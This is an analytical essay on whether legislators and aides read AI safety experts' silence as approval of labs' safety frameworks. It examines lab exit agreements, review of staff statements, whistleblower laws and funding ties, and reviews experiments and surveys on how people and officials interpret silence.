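Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had a strong reason to keep quiet that outsiders could not have known about. Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained the company's exit agreement and reported that it banned former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose vested equity that was probably worth millions of dollars.

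Piper's article, excerpted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, also reports that when senior staff resigned without explaining why, outsiders wondered whether the company had forced them out or whether they had resigned in protest against some dangerous secret project. In this case silence made people suspicious, but unexplained resignations look more alarming than a researcher who stays and says nothing.

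Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week it was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and promising not to cancel their equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI now says it has non-disparagement clauses only where both sides have agreed not to disparage each other. It still has confidentiality clauses that could limit some public disclosures, with exceptions for internal reports and reports to regulators.

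Anthropic had used similar clauses on a smaller scale. One of its cofounders said in 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, though without threatening anyone's equity, and had begun removing them that June. The company promised not to enforce old agreements against people who raised safety concerns. The cofounder also said some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal that they had signed one. A former employee replied that their own agreement had clearly forbidden them from revealing this.

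Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, its former director of global public policy. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach. Her dispute is not about AI safety, but people leaving Meta's AI teams could infer that the company might enforce any similar agreement they signed.

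A standard exit agreement silences many former employees at once, so the silence of fifty is little better evidence of approval than the silence of one. Before Piper's report, an official could not have discovered the agreement even by asking, because an honest answer would have broken it. An official can now ask a former employee whether they are free to criticise the company, and should treat a refusal to answer as informative.

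### Reviewing what staff publish and say

Labs also influence what current employees say. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. The employee says that most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, and that researchers avoided starting projects they didn't expect to be able to publish.

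A former OpenAI researcher quoted in the same article said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. This is testimony about one company, and companies have legitimate reasons to review papers, such as protecting trade secrets. If the account is accurate, though, lab employees can praise their company's safety work more easily than they can criticize it. An employee's silence should then make an official slightly less confident that the employee approves.

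Companies limit interviews in similar ways. As Nanda understands it, a large company lets employees talk to journalists and appear on podcasts only if it trusts them not to produce embarrassing headlines. Communications departments often require podcasts to give them editing rights. An employee who broke the rules would probably lose permission to do interviews, and their job might be at risk only if they kept giving interviews against instructions. A researcher can also use jargon to make an alarming idea less quotable, for instance by saying that a model might "self-exfiltrate" instead of saying that it might escape from its data centre.

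Nanda thinks audiences should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. But Nanda conceded that people who watched a recent long interview without knowing this might draw some wrong conclusions, and called that a real downside. Critics in the same discussion said that listeners mostly hear cheerful talk about technical progress and come away thinking the scientists have things under control.

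Officials can easily find out that a lab reviews its staff's statements, because nearly every large company does, but they can't see a paragraph that a lawyer deleted or a study that nobody started. Review lowers the objection rate across a whole lab, but probably by different amounts at different labs. An Anthropic employee who wanted a worldwide moratorium on advancing AI capabilities reported regularly discussing such views inside the company with little social penalty, but doubted that this would be true elsewhere.

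### Influence inside the lab

Some lab researchers keep quiet because they expect to do more good that way. Nanda argued that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues enough to reduce Nanda's influence at Google DeepMind. Nanda might use that influence to persuade engineers to use safer techniques, or to be heard by senior people on difficult decisions. Nanda didn't expect a lab to fire someone for a public statement, because firing them would risk creating a martyr. Nanda worried more that executives would come to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers.

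One person's statement could therefore harm everyone else in the group, so colleagues have a reason to discourage it. They also all have the same reason to keep quiet, whatever they think of the lab.

The fear can be vaguer than that. A researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being afraid to talk publicly, but in hindsight often couldn't identify anything worth fearing. At one point this person was roughly indifferent about leaving OpenAI but still scared of angering people enough to get fired. Ishual describes friends at labs who worried about losing face with colleagues if they publicly supported an international agreement, even one that would bind every company equally.

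Nanda recommended that anyone who wanted to change a lab's culture use internal memos and discussions rather than public statements. Officials can learn of objections made this way only through private conversations, and even then researchers may be careful about what they say.

### What whistleblower rules protect

Recent laws make it safer to object, mainly in private. California's SB 53 and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, protect covered employees who tell the authorities that a developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

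Company policies vary more on speaking to the press. The Future of Life Institute scored companies from 0 to 10 on whether they protect responsible disclosures to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Google got 10, OpenAI 5, and Anthropic and Meta 0. The institute based Google's score on the company's survey answers because Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy.

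These protections may lead more employees to report problems without increasing the number of objections that legislators see. They could even reduce that number, if people who would once have gone to a journalist now go to the Attorney General. OpenAI says its policy specifically protects disclosures to agencies that enforce laws, which wouldn't obviously cover an employee who tells a legislative aide what they think when the aide calls to ask.

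### Funders and friends

Many AI safety organisations get their money from a small group of donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The largest is probably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, reports that the funder has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI.

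The same people also move between labs, evaluators and funders. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving and other organisations in the movement. Friendships and relationships also connect people across these organisations, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety researchers have close friends at a frontier lab. These ties can make a researcher hesitate to call a lab's safety framework worthless, even if nobody has told them to hold back.

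There is less evidence that funding ties have kept anybody quiet. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith. Someone who regularly talks to the AI staff who worked at Open Philanthropy said those staff never applied pressure to play down concerns. Funding ties give an official a reason to give less weight to several experts' silence at once, but they don't show that those experts would otherwise have objected.

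Officials can detect financial ties much more easily than personal ones, by reading lists of grants and asking organisations who pays them. For example, OpenAI told the institute that it had no financial ties to METR or the two government testing bodies, but did not say the same of Apollo Research, Irregular or SecureBio. Google DeepMind pays outside evaluators and says that the payments never depend on their conclusions.

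### The 2025 subpoenas

During its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it. One went to Encode, a small advocacy group that had worked on SB 53. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, revealed the subpoena in October 2025. He said OpenAI had demanded private messages about the bill, and he accused the company of intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind groups opposing its restructuring.

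OpenAI's subpoenas did not silence Encode, if that was the aim. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sat on the panel that gave OpenAI a C in 2026. Joshua Achiam also criticized the subpoenas while working at OpenAI, and wrote that doing so might put his career at risk.

A prominent group with a lawyer on staff can turn a subpoena into publicity, but a group with three employees may decide that criticising OpenAI isn't worth the legal bills, and probably wouldn't announce that decision. An official could easily have found out about the subpoenas, but not about any criticism they deterred. Any deterrent effect would also have reached organisations that only read about the subpoenas, mainly making them less willing to criticise OpenAI rather than labs in general.

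### Moderation as a strategy

Some experts speak to officials but choose their words carefully. In 2026 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, accused effective altruists of coordinating to play down their concerns. He said they avoid looking alarmist so that they will have allies and influence at an important moment, but never decide that the moment has arrived.

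The writer Scott Alexander disagreed, pointing out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly given a 25% chance of things going really badly. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, had called the situation terrifying and said that the world would probably pause AI development if everyone thought as he did. Alexander accepted, though, that Open Philanthropy worded its public statements carefully. The person who had denied feeling pressure from its staff called Bensinger's account a straw man, but agreed that some effective altruists are shy about what they believe.

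Some AI safety experts probably moderate what they say to officials deliberately, though the extent of this is disputed. Experts discuss strategy with one another and often reach the same view of what officials will tolerate, so many of them hold back at once. An official may not notice that an expert is leaving anything out. For example, the expert might suggest three improvements to a framework without mentioning that they consider the whole approach inadequate.

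Other experts are waiting for a better time. The Anthropic employee who supported a moratorium was not campaigning for one in 2025, but wanted to prepare for a push after a warning shot or a rise in public concern. Another researcher had signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause and later thought it had been premature. This researcher argued that early calls could look like false alarms and use up political support that would be more valuable later.

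Officials can detect some of this by reading what experts write for each other. Much of the community argues on public forums, often with surprising frankness, and the Anthropic employee's comment was public. But an official would need the time to look and would have to know which forum to read.

### Silence that is agreement

Some experts stay silent because they don't disagree with the labs. Nanda didn't call for a ban mainly because it seemed politically unrealistic and unlikely to work well if governments tried it. Nanda also doubted that making AI safe was so hard that every plan within the current approach would fail. Nanda asked critics to consider whether lab employees simply disagreed with them before concluding that their jobs had corrupted them.

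Others were more positive about their work. One OpenAI employee felt good about accelerating AI capabilities and thought superintelligence had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades. This person opposed banning or pausing AI, partly because that would deprive people of the benefits, but would happily support a pre-emptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. Another participant also opposed a ban or pause but defended an OpenAI colleague's right to criticise the race.

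An official should not assume that these people agree with everything their employer does. Someone can oppose a ban and still think their employer's safety framework is poor. Someone can also have a favourable view of one lab and a very unfavourable view of the industry. The Anthropic employee who wanted a moratorium also thought that working on capabilities there was probably good on balance, because it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence.

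When critics leave a lab, approval also becomes more common among the researchers who stay. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, and 60 approve of its framework while 40 don't. If half of the critics leave, 60 of the remaining 80 approve. If none of the 80 speaks publicly, an official who assumes that a silent researcher approves will be right three times out of four. But the share who approve has risen from 60% to 75% without any change to the framework or to anyone's opinion of it.

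## Experiments on what people infer from silence

Experiments by psychologists and economists give limited support to the idea that people take silence for approval. Many participants didn't notice that anything was missing. When participants did consider a silent person's opinion, they tended to assume it matched their own, and when someone openly refused to take a side, they suspected hidden disagreement. They came closest to reading silence as approval when they assumed that people outside the conversation agreed with whoever had spoken.

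### Overlooking what is missing

Omission neglect is the failure to notice that relevant information is missing, and much of the research on it is about shopping. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues) reports three experiments on why people who know only a little about a product judge it more extremely and more confidently than they should. A shopper who reads that a camera is light and takes sharp pictures may decide it is excellent without wondering about the battery. A policymaker's aide could likewise be impressed by the detailed thresholds for biological weapons in an AI lab's safety framework and never wonder what outside experts think of them.

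People are more likely to notice an omission when the judgment is near and concrete than when it is distant and abstract, according to the studies in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*. An aide with a memo due on Friday about one company's framework may therefore notice that no expert has commented on it, while a legislator thinking about AI policy over the next decade probably won't notice what experts have left unsaid.

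*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) tested whether people allow for information that a selective process has hidden from them, as when news media report events but not non-events. Some participants corrected fully for what they couldn't see. Many others ignored it and stated exactly the beliefs they would have held if the visible information had been all there was.

Suppose six experts privately score a lab's framework out of 10, and their scores are 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9, an average of 5.5. If confidentiality agreements stop the three critics from publishing, an official who doesn't think about the missing scores will put expert opinion at 8. If only the critics publish, the same official will put it at 3. Because the *AI Safety Index* and other public criticism are easy to find, omission neglect could make officials judge labs either too favorably or too harshly.

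People can also underreact to silence even when they notice that somebody is withholding information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple version of the disclosure games from economic theory. Senders revealed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of what senders withheld unless they had repeated feedback. In theory, receivers treat silence as bad news, so senders should end up revealing everything except the very worst information. On average, senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately, and their predictions were strongly related to how much they withheld. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes a series of experiments in which people were also much too forgiving when sellers deliberately left out information.

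If officials behave like these receivers, they will think too well of a lab that doesn't publish its test results. But in theory, silence from an expert who wants stricter rules is evidence in a framework's favor, so officials who make too little of that silence will underrate the framework. This is nearly the reverse of the campaigners' complaint. The error may be small. In the earlier example of an expert who had probably not read the document, an official who ignored the silence would misjudge the flaw by only four points out of 100.

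### Filling in the silent person's opinion

*The Sounds of Silence* (Weaver and Hamby, 2019) reports three experiments on conversations in which some people gave opinions and others said nothing. Weaver and Hamby asked participants what they thought the silent people believed, and compared these guesses with participants' guesses about people outside the conversation.

Participants assumed that the silent members agreed with them, even when most of the speakers took the opposite view. Weaver and Hamby suggest that participants imagined why they would have kept quiet, given their own opinion, and assumed the silent person had the same reason. Someone who dislikes a lab's framework might think, "I would have said nothing to avoid an argument, so that's probably what she is doing," while someone who likes it might think, "I would have had nothing to add." Both would conclude that the silent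 person agrees with them.

By contrast, the more often speakers in the group expressed an opinion, the more participants generally expected people outside the conversation to share it.

Most AI safety experts take no part in any given conversation between a lab and an official. Suppose a legislator hears the lab's policy staff, a trade association and a friendly academic all praise a new framework. If the legislator reasons as Weaver and Hamby's participants did, they will expect the absent experts to like it too. Weaver and Hamby's result is the strongest experimental support for the idea that silence works as endorsement, but the inference depends on who has been speaking, since a legislator who had heard three critics would expect the absent experts to be critical.

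The University of Bath's *Bystander support is crucial for tackling anti-social behaviour* summarises three studies of what happens when one person confronts somebody over mistreatment or other harmful behaviour. Support from bystanders strongly signalled to onlookers that the behaviour was unacceptable. When bystanders stayed silent or changed the subject, onlookers could take this as a lack of agreement with the objector.

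A safety researcher who criticises a lab at a hearing could lose credibility in the same way if colleagues stay silent. Unlike most bystanders to mistreatment, though, those colleagues may not have seen what the critic is objecting to. An official who decides from their silence that the colleagues don't agree with the critic would also need a further step to conclude that they approve of the lab.

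### When someone declines to take a side

An open refusal to answer gives people more to interpret. Silver and Shaw (2022), in *When and Why "Staying out of It" Backfires in Moral and Political Disagreements*, ran eleven experiments on such refusals with 4,383 participants in all. In one, 301 online workers read about a judge, a businessman or a state representative who was asked about abortion, kneeling during the national anthem or Confederate statues. Each replied that the issue was complex and that they couldn't take a side. Silver and Shaw varied only what the speaker's audience believed.

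Participants then guessed the speaker's real opinion on a scale from −3 (strongly liberal) to +3 (strongly conservative). Their average guess was +1.11 when the audience was liberal and −0.89 when it was conservative, so they inferred opposite opinions from the same words. This is probably because a speaker who agreed with the audience could have pleased them by truthfully saying so.

The differences between audiences in this experiment were very large (1.4 to 2.4 standard deviations, depending on the scenario), but they were smaller when participants watched real people. Silver and Shaw showed 187 people at a university a clip of the owner of the Kansas City Chiefs avoiding a question about kneeling. The average guesses were +0.24 for a liberal audience and −0.04 for a conservative one, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations that was not quite statistically significant. When 300 online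 workers watched a member of the Backstreet Boys say he was politically neutral, the average guesses were +0.38 and −0.34, a difference of 0.72. Written scenarios may therefore exaggerate how much an official would infer from a real expert's refusal to take a position.

People who declined to take a side also lost trust. In an experiment with 401 participants, a businessman considering a run for office either avoided the kneeling question or openly disagreed with his audience. Participants rated his trustworthiness at 3.48 out of 7 if he avoided the question and 5.39 if he disagreed. Even participants who shared the audience's opinion trusted him more when he disagreed.

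Silver and Shaw then tested whether this distrust affected behaviour when money was involved. They had 600 participants state a view on gun ownership, see an anonymous partner's response, and play a game for a cash bonus, in which each player chose whether to cooperate.

| Partner's response | Perceived opposition (−3 to +3) | Trust (1 to 7) | Participants who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | −2.30 | 5.27 | 90.1% |
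| Declined to take a side | +0.60 | 4.20 | 70.5% |
| Disagreed | +2.42 | 5.07 | 72.7% |

Participants thought that partners who declined to give their view were mildly opposed to them, and cooperated with these partners about as often as with open opponents. In a separate experiment, 402 people had to choose between a partner who disagreed with them and one who had declined to give a view, and 61% chose the one who disagreed.

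Experts who decline to comment in order to keep an official's goodwill may therefore be making a common mistake. Silver and Shaw asked 495 people to imagine that they needed their colleagues' trust to win a promotion but disagreed with them about a political issue. Sixty-three percent said they would try to stay out of it if a colleague asked for their opinion.

The reason a speaker gives for not answering affects what people infer. In one experiment, 548 people read about a new acquaintance who avoided a question on gun control. Perceived opposition was 0.81 when the acquaintance gave no reason and 0.78 when the reason was a personal rule against discussing politics with friends. It fell to 0.27 for "there are good arguments on both sides" and 0.23 for "I don't know enough". People also rated the acquaintance who gave that last reason as less knowledgeable about the subject than one who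 openly disagreed (2.79 versus 4.19 out of 7).

Many safety experts could truthfully tell an aide that they haven't read a particular framework. That answer would probably stop the aide from suspecting a hidden objection, although the aide might not call again.

Participants reacted mainly to the suspicion that the speaker was hiding something. In an experiment with 499 people, a judge who called himself neutral on gun control two weeks before an election seemed somewhat opposed to his audience (0.45), while a judge who said the same thing two weeks before retiring did not (−0.05). In another experiment, with 525 people, a candidate for office declined to take a side on border security. When participants also learned that she had privately told her husband she was neutral, perceived opposition fell from 0.78 to 0.03 and trust rose from 3.04 to 5.02.

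It's harder to predict how officials would interpret silence from an evaluator whose contract with a lab forbids public comment. The contract explains the silence whatever the evaluator thinks, but the evaluator may also want the lab's business, and an official who knows that could suspect the evaluator of withholding criticism. Silver and Shaw didn't test silence required by a contract. They suspect that people are more forgiving of judges, senior bureaucrats and journalists, whose jobs require neutrality, and the same might apply to government employees who test AI models.

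Newer experiments suggest that people may also interpret a refusal to take a side as apathy. Kelly (2026), in *Staying neutral can hurt your reputation, study finds*, reports on eleven studies by Gabrielle Adams, Rachel Ruttan and Katherine DeCelles. In one, 600 online participants read about a colleague who supported, opposed or was neutral on increasing immigration. They rated the neutral colleague's morality as low as that of a colleague who disagreed with them. In another, 605 people imagined a dinner guest commenting on a proposed site for supervised drug injection. They saw a neutral guest as more strategic and more anxious to avoid conflict than one who took a side, but also as more apathetic and indecisive. A legislator who saw a neutral expert this way might conclude that the expert didn't much care whether the framework was good.

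In all these experiments, the person who stayed out of a dispute said so. Xueming Luo, Todd Schifeling and colleagues studied companies that said nothing during Blackout Tuesday, a 2020 social media protest connected with Black Lives Matter. According to the Fox School of Business' summary, *When Corporate Silence Is Costly*, these companies gained Instagram followers more slowly and received fewer likes, especially when their peers took part. Companies serving narrow markets suffered less because their silence was less visible.

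On Blackout Tuesday, Instagram users could see who had posted and who hadn't. When a lab publishes a safety framework, there is no similar display of which experts have commented and which haven't. An open letter is more like the Instagram case because an aide can check whether a particular researcher signed it, so officials may read more into a missing signature than into silence about a framework.

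### How two legislators would read the same silence

When a lab publishes a new framework, one legislator may already favour the lab and another may distrust it. If neither has heard what safety experts think of the framework, the experiments suggest several conclusions they might reach.

| How the legislator treats the silence | If the legislator favours the lab | If the legislator distrusts the lab |
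|---|---|---|
| Doesn't notice it | Has no belief about the silent experts | Has no belief about the silent experts |
| Assumes the experts share the legislator's opinion | Thinks they approve | Thinks they disapprove |
| Suspects they are hiding disagreement with the legislator | Thinks they disapprove | Thinks they approve |
| Assumes they agree with whoever has spoken | Thinks they approve if most speakers did | Thinks they approve if most speakers did |

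If legislators assume that experts share their opinion, silence will rarely change a vote, because they will take it as support for the view they already hold. It might still make them more confident and less inclined to call an expert. The assumption could also mislead researchers. If seven of a committee's twelve members favour a lab and five oppose it, seven will say that the experts approve and five will say that they disapprove. A researcher who interviewed only the seven would wrongly conclude that officials in general read silence as approval.

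A legislator who distrusts the lab would overestimate experts' approval of it if they suspected that silence hid disagreement with their own view. They ask an expert about the framework, hear "I'd rather not comment", and decide that the expert must be on the lab's side. A legislator who supports the lab would suspect that the same answer hid a criticism. Experts who privately share the first legislator's distrust could lose an ally by being cautious.

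That prediction assumes a private conversation in which the expert knows the legislator's opinion. At a public hearing, the two legislators might reach the same conclusion. Silver and Shaw's participants based their guesses on the audience's opinion, and the participants' own politics made no consistent difference. If most of the committee favours the lab and an expert declines to judge the lab's framework, both legislators may suspect that the expert thinks the framework is bad.

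The most likely outcome depends on how the silence came about. Nobody asks most experts about most frameworks, so legislators will usually not think about their silence. If a colleague asks a legislator what the experts think, the legislator will probably go by the people they have heard from. Projection is more likely when a known expert is in the room but says nothing, and suspicion is more likely when an expert refuses to answer a direct question.

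### From participants to officials

Silver and Shaw's participants were mostly online workers, with some university samples. Adams and her colleagues also used online participants, plus a nationally representative sample in one study. Legislators and their aides may interpret silence differently from these participants. They regularly hear evasive answers in their work, and many give them, so they may be quicker to suspect that silence is strategic. They also know that an expert can have ordinary reasons for not commenting, such as an employer's media policy.

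The topics also differed. Nearly everyone knows what the two sides of the gun debate believe, so participants could easily guess what a person who wouldn't answer might be hiding. There are no such familiar sides on whether a lab has set its threshold for cyberattacks too high, so an aide who suspected that an expert was hiding an opinion might not be able to work out what it was.

Most of the scenarios were hypothetical, and participants played the games for small bonuses. Officials have more reason to check their impressions, because misjudging expert opinion on an important bill could embarrass them publicly. But an official with many other bills to read may give the matter less thought than a participant with nothing else to do.

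The most serious limitation is that participants in the experiments on refusals didn't have to notice the refusal themselves. Silver and Shaw told them who had declined to take a side, and usually then asked what that person believed. In the experiment where participants chose a partner, Silver and Shaw left out the question about beliefs to check whether asking it was causing the distrust. The distrust remained, but participants still saw a message saying that their partner had declined. A policy aide gets no such message when a safety researcher decides not to write about a framework.

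A researcher could avoid much of this by giving legislative aides three versions of the same memo about a lab's framework. One would not mention experts, another would state that no expert had objected, and the third would state that four named experts had read the framework and declined to comment. If aides rated the framework higher when told that no expert had objected than when experts were not mentioned, they would be treating silence as evidence in its favour. Asking aides beforehand what they thought of the lab would show whether they were projecting their own views onto the experts. The researcher could also compare memos that aides wrote unprompted to learn how often they mention experts' silence.

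Unlike the participants, officials also have staff who can call an expert and ask, and they deal with many of the same groups year after year. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they lacked repeated feedback, so experience might make officials better at interpreting silence, but only if they eventually find out what the silent person knew or thought. A committee that has worked with a trade association for ten years has seen how it behaves when it dislikes a bill. Few legislators can have that much experience with AI safety researchers, whose field was still tiny a few years ago.

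## Studies of legislators and their staff

Political scientists have studied how officials judge the opinions of people they seldom hear from, usually voters rather than experts. Officials tended to assume that the public agreed with them, or with the groups that contacted their offices most. Legislators also respond when someone sends them expert information about AI, but none of the studies below tested what legislators conclude when experts say nothing.

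### What congressional staff think voters want

Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, 2018) surveyed staff who advise members of Congress on how to vote. In August 2016, they emailed the chief of staff and legislative director, or the nearest equivalent, in every House and Senate office. They received 101 replies from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6%. Democratic offices supplied 54% of the replies but employed only 43% of senior staff. The respondents were otherwise much like senior staff in general.

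The staff guessed what percentage of their constituents supported each of five policies: background checks on gun sales, limits on carbon dioxide emissions, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, more infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues compared the guesses with estimates of actual opinion in each district or state, taken mostly from a national survey of about 50,000 people.

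Many staffers' guesses about their constituents' opinions were far off. Support for background checks ranged from 73% to 95% across constituencies, but 91% of staff underestimated it. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it.

Staff who favoured a policy gave higher estimates of its public support than staff who opposed it. The gap between the two groups' errors ranged from 17 percentage points on infrastructure to 36 on guns. Online participants in Weaver and Hamby's experiments made the same kind of mistake when they assumed that silent people agreed with them. In *Elites misperceive the public*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode about later research, a guest describes a persistent and fairly large tendency for policy elites to believe that the public shares their views.

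The staff had worked in Congress for nine years on average, but those who had been there longer were no more accurate. This weakens the hope that officials will learn to interpret experts' silence with practice.

These results could lend some support to the worry that policymakers read silence as approval. All five questions were about changing existing policy, and on each one staff underestimated support for the change more often than they overestimated it, which is consistent with assuming that people who hadn't complained were content. But that assumption can't explain why Republican staff overestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act. Projection explains the health care answers better, since staff in each party erred towards their own side.

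### Groups that get in touch

Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups had a less accurate picture of their constituents. This is only a correlation, and offices may seek out groups they already agree with, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues included two experiments in the survey.

One was a list experiment, a way of asking about something people may not want to admit. Half the staff saw a list of four kinds of people who might have given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year, such as a business representative or a colleague from the other party. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had given their member campaign money. Everyone reported only how many items applied to them. The average was 2.84 for the shorter list and 3.30 for the longer one, which implies that about 45% of staff had gained a new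 perspective after talking to a donor group. Because there were so few respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to nearly 100%.

In the other experiment, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked staff to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill. They varied who wrote the letters, how many there were, whether they supported the bill and how similar their wording was. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62% of staff thought the letters were at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions. Only 34% thought so when the writers were ordinary constituents, and 29% when they belonged to a nonprofit citizens' group. The percentages are imprecise because each group had between 17 and 36 staff, but the gap between companies and nonprofits is large.

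If aides judged AI experts the same way, letters from a lab's employees might impress them more than letters from a safety nonprofit. But the result might not apply to AI experts, because the staff in this experiment were judging what voters wanted, which a company with thousands of local workers may well know. An aide judging whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good has less reason to favour the company. Somebody had also written in every version of the experiment, so it can't show what staff conclude about a group that doesn't write.

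The follow-up interviews, in which eighteen of the staff described how their offices track opinion, come closer to answering that question. Offices generally log every call, email, letter and fax in a database, which can show how many people support or oppose a bill. Staff often use these tallies when they recommend a vote, and at weekly meetings they review which issues constituents have raised most.

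Suppose an office gets 40 messages in favour of an AI bill and 10 against. A safety researcher who doesn't write changes neither number, and the tally doesn't record that researchers were absent. An aide may conclude that the bill is popular but has no reason to conclude anything about what experts think. This is good evidence that officials often don't notice silence, at least when they handle constituents' messages.

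State politicians also misjudge public opinion. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), Broockman and Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 about their constituents' opinions on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. In a 2017 draft, Broockman and Skovron attributed much of the error to Republicans.

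Projection alone can't explain why Democrats made this mistake, since Democrats who assumed that voters shared their views would have erred in the other direction. According to Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' summary of the research, part of the explanation is that conservatives were more likely to contact their elected officials. The politicians seem to have treated the people they heard from as representative of everyone else.

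Officials could make the same mistake about AI experts. If a legislator's office hears from five people with technical credentials, and four of them work for labs, the legislator may think that most experts side with the labs. The independent experts' silence would contribute to that error, but the legislator would be relying on what the lab employees said. If the office had heard from nobody, the silence would not have this effect.

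### Who testifies

Congressional committees choose most of their witnesses, so an expert may be absent because nobody invited them. Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You compiled records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that partisan considerations affected how much information committees sought from outsiders and which outsiders they asked. A legislator who notices that no safety researcher testified should check who chose the witnesses before inferring what researchers think.

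*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines the votes, testimony and debates on four state AI measures enacted between 2019 and 2022, two of them in Colorado.

In 2021 Colorado considered a bill on insurers' use of AI in pricing. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents testified against it or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified in favour. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

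A year later the state considered a bill to restrict facial recognition. Six academics gave evidence, more than any other type of witness, and all supported the restrictions. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, and it won more Republican votes than the insurance bill had.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest that academics helped win over Republicans. They may have, but the bills also differed in subject, and the insurance industry fought the first one much harder than anybody fought the second. It's also unclear whether any legislator noticed in 2021 that academics were missing, since 26 other witnesses argued for and against the bill.

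In 2019 an Illinois House committee held a hearing on a bill requiring employers to notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to analyse video interviews. Nobody testified, and the committee approved the bill without debate. On the House floor, supporters presented the notification requirement as something both parties could accept. They defended a modest bill on its merits, and nothing in Jacobson and colleagues' account suggests they cited experts' silence as a reason to vote for it.

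### Whom officials want to hear from about AI

Officials who value experts' opinions have more reason to wonder about experts' silence. Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed state legislators, emailing invitations to 7,355 in December 2021 and receiving 129 responses (about 2%) from 44 states. The legislators ranked how important it was to listen to seven groups about AI: academic researchers and think tanks, private companies, advocacy groups, members of the public, the federal government, international bodies and the media.

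On AI policy in general, Democrats ranked academics and think tanks second on average, and Republicans ranked them third. Both parties ranked them second on its ethical and social implications and third on security and economic competitiveness. The parties differed most on private companies, which Republicans ranked a standard deviation higher than Democrats did.

These rankings suggest that many legislators would care if they knew that academics objected to a lab's safety framework. They are less informative about the AI safety community, whose members fall into several of these categories. A Berkeley professor is an academic, an organiser at Encode is an advocate, and a safety researcher at Google DeepMind works for a private company. Republican legislators might give the DeepMind researcher's opinion more weight because of the employer, and Democrats might give it less.

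The survey also predates ChatGPT, and legislators have heard far more about AI since then. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports on a newer survey by the consultancy Penta Group, in which 27% of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff said that AI itself informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI roughly level with experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day, most often for background research.

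An aide who asks a chatbot what experts think of a framework could learn about criticism that a quick news search would miss. But a chatbot can't report an objection that an evaluator raised only with the lab, and an aide who gets a confident summary may be less likely to call the evaluator.

Many officials also say they know too little to make decisions about AI. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Across the two surveys, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs and 30% felt adequately informed. In a June 2023 YouGov poll of British MPs, reported in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% felt they understood AI's implications for citizens and society.

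Local officials had opinions about AI policy even though they felt uninformed. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and support among Republicans rose from 43% to 68%. Most local officials (57%) also thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so they had little reason to follow experts' arguments about particular labs.

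Forty Ohio legislators answered an anonymous poll in March 2026. According to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), 73% of the Democrats wanted federal regulation, while the Republicans split between state regulation (40%), federal regulation (28%) and no opinion (24%). Legislators who haven't decided which level of government should regulate AI probably don't track who has commented on OpenAI's safety framework.

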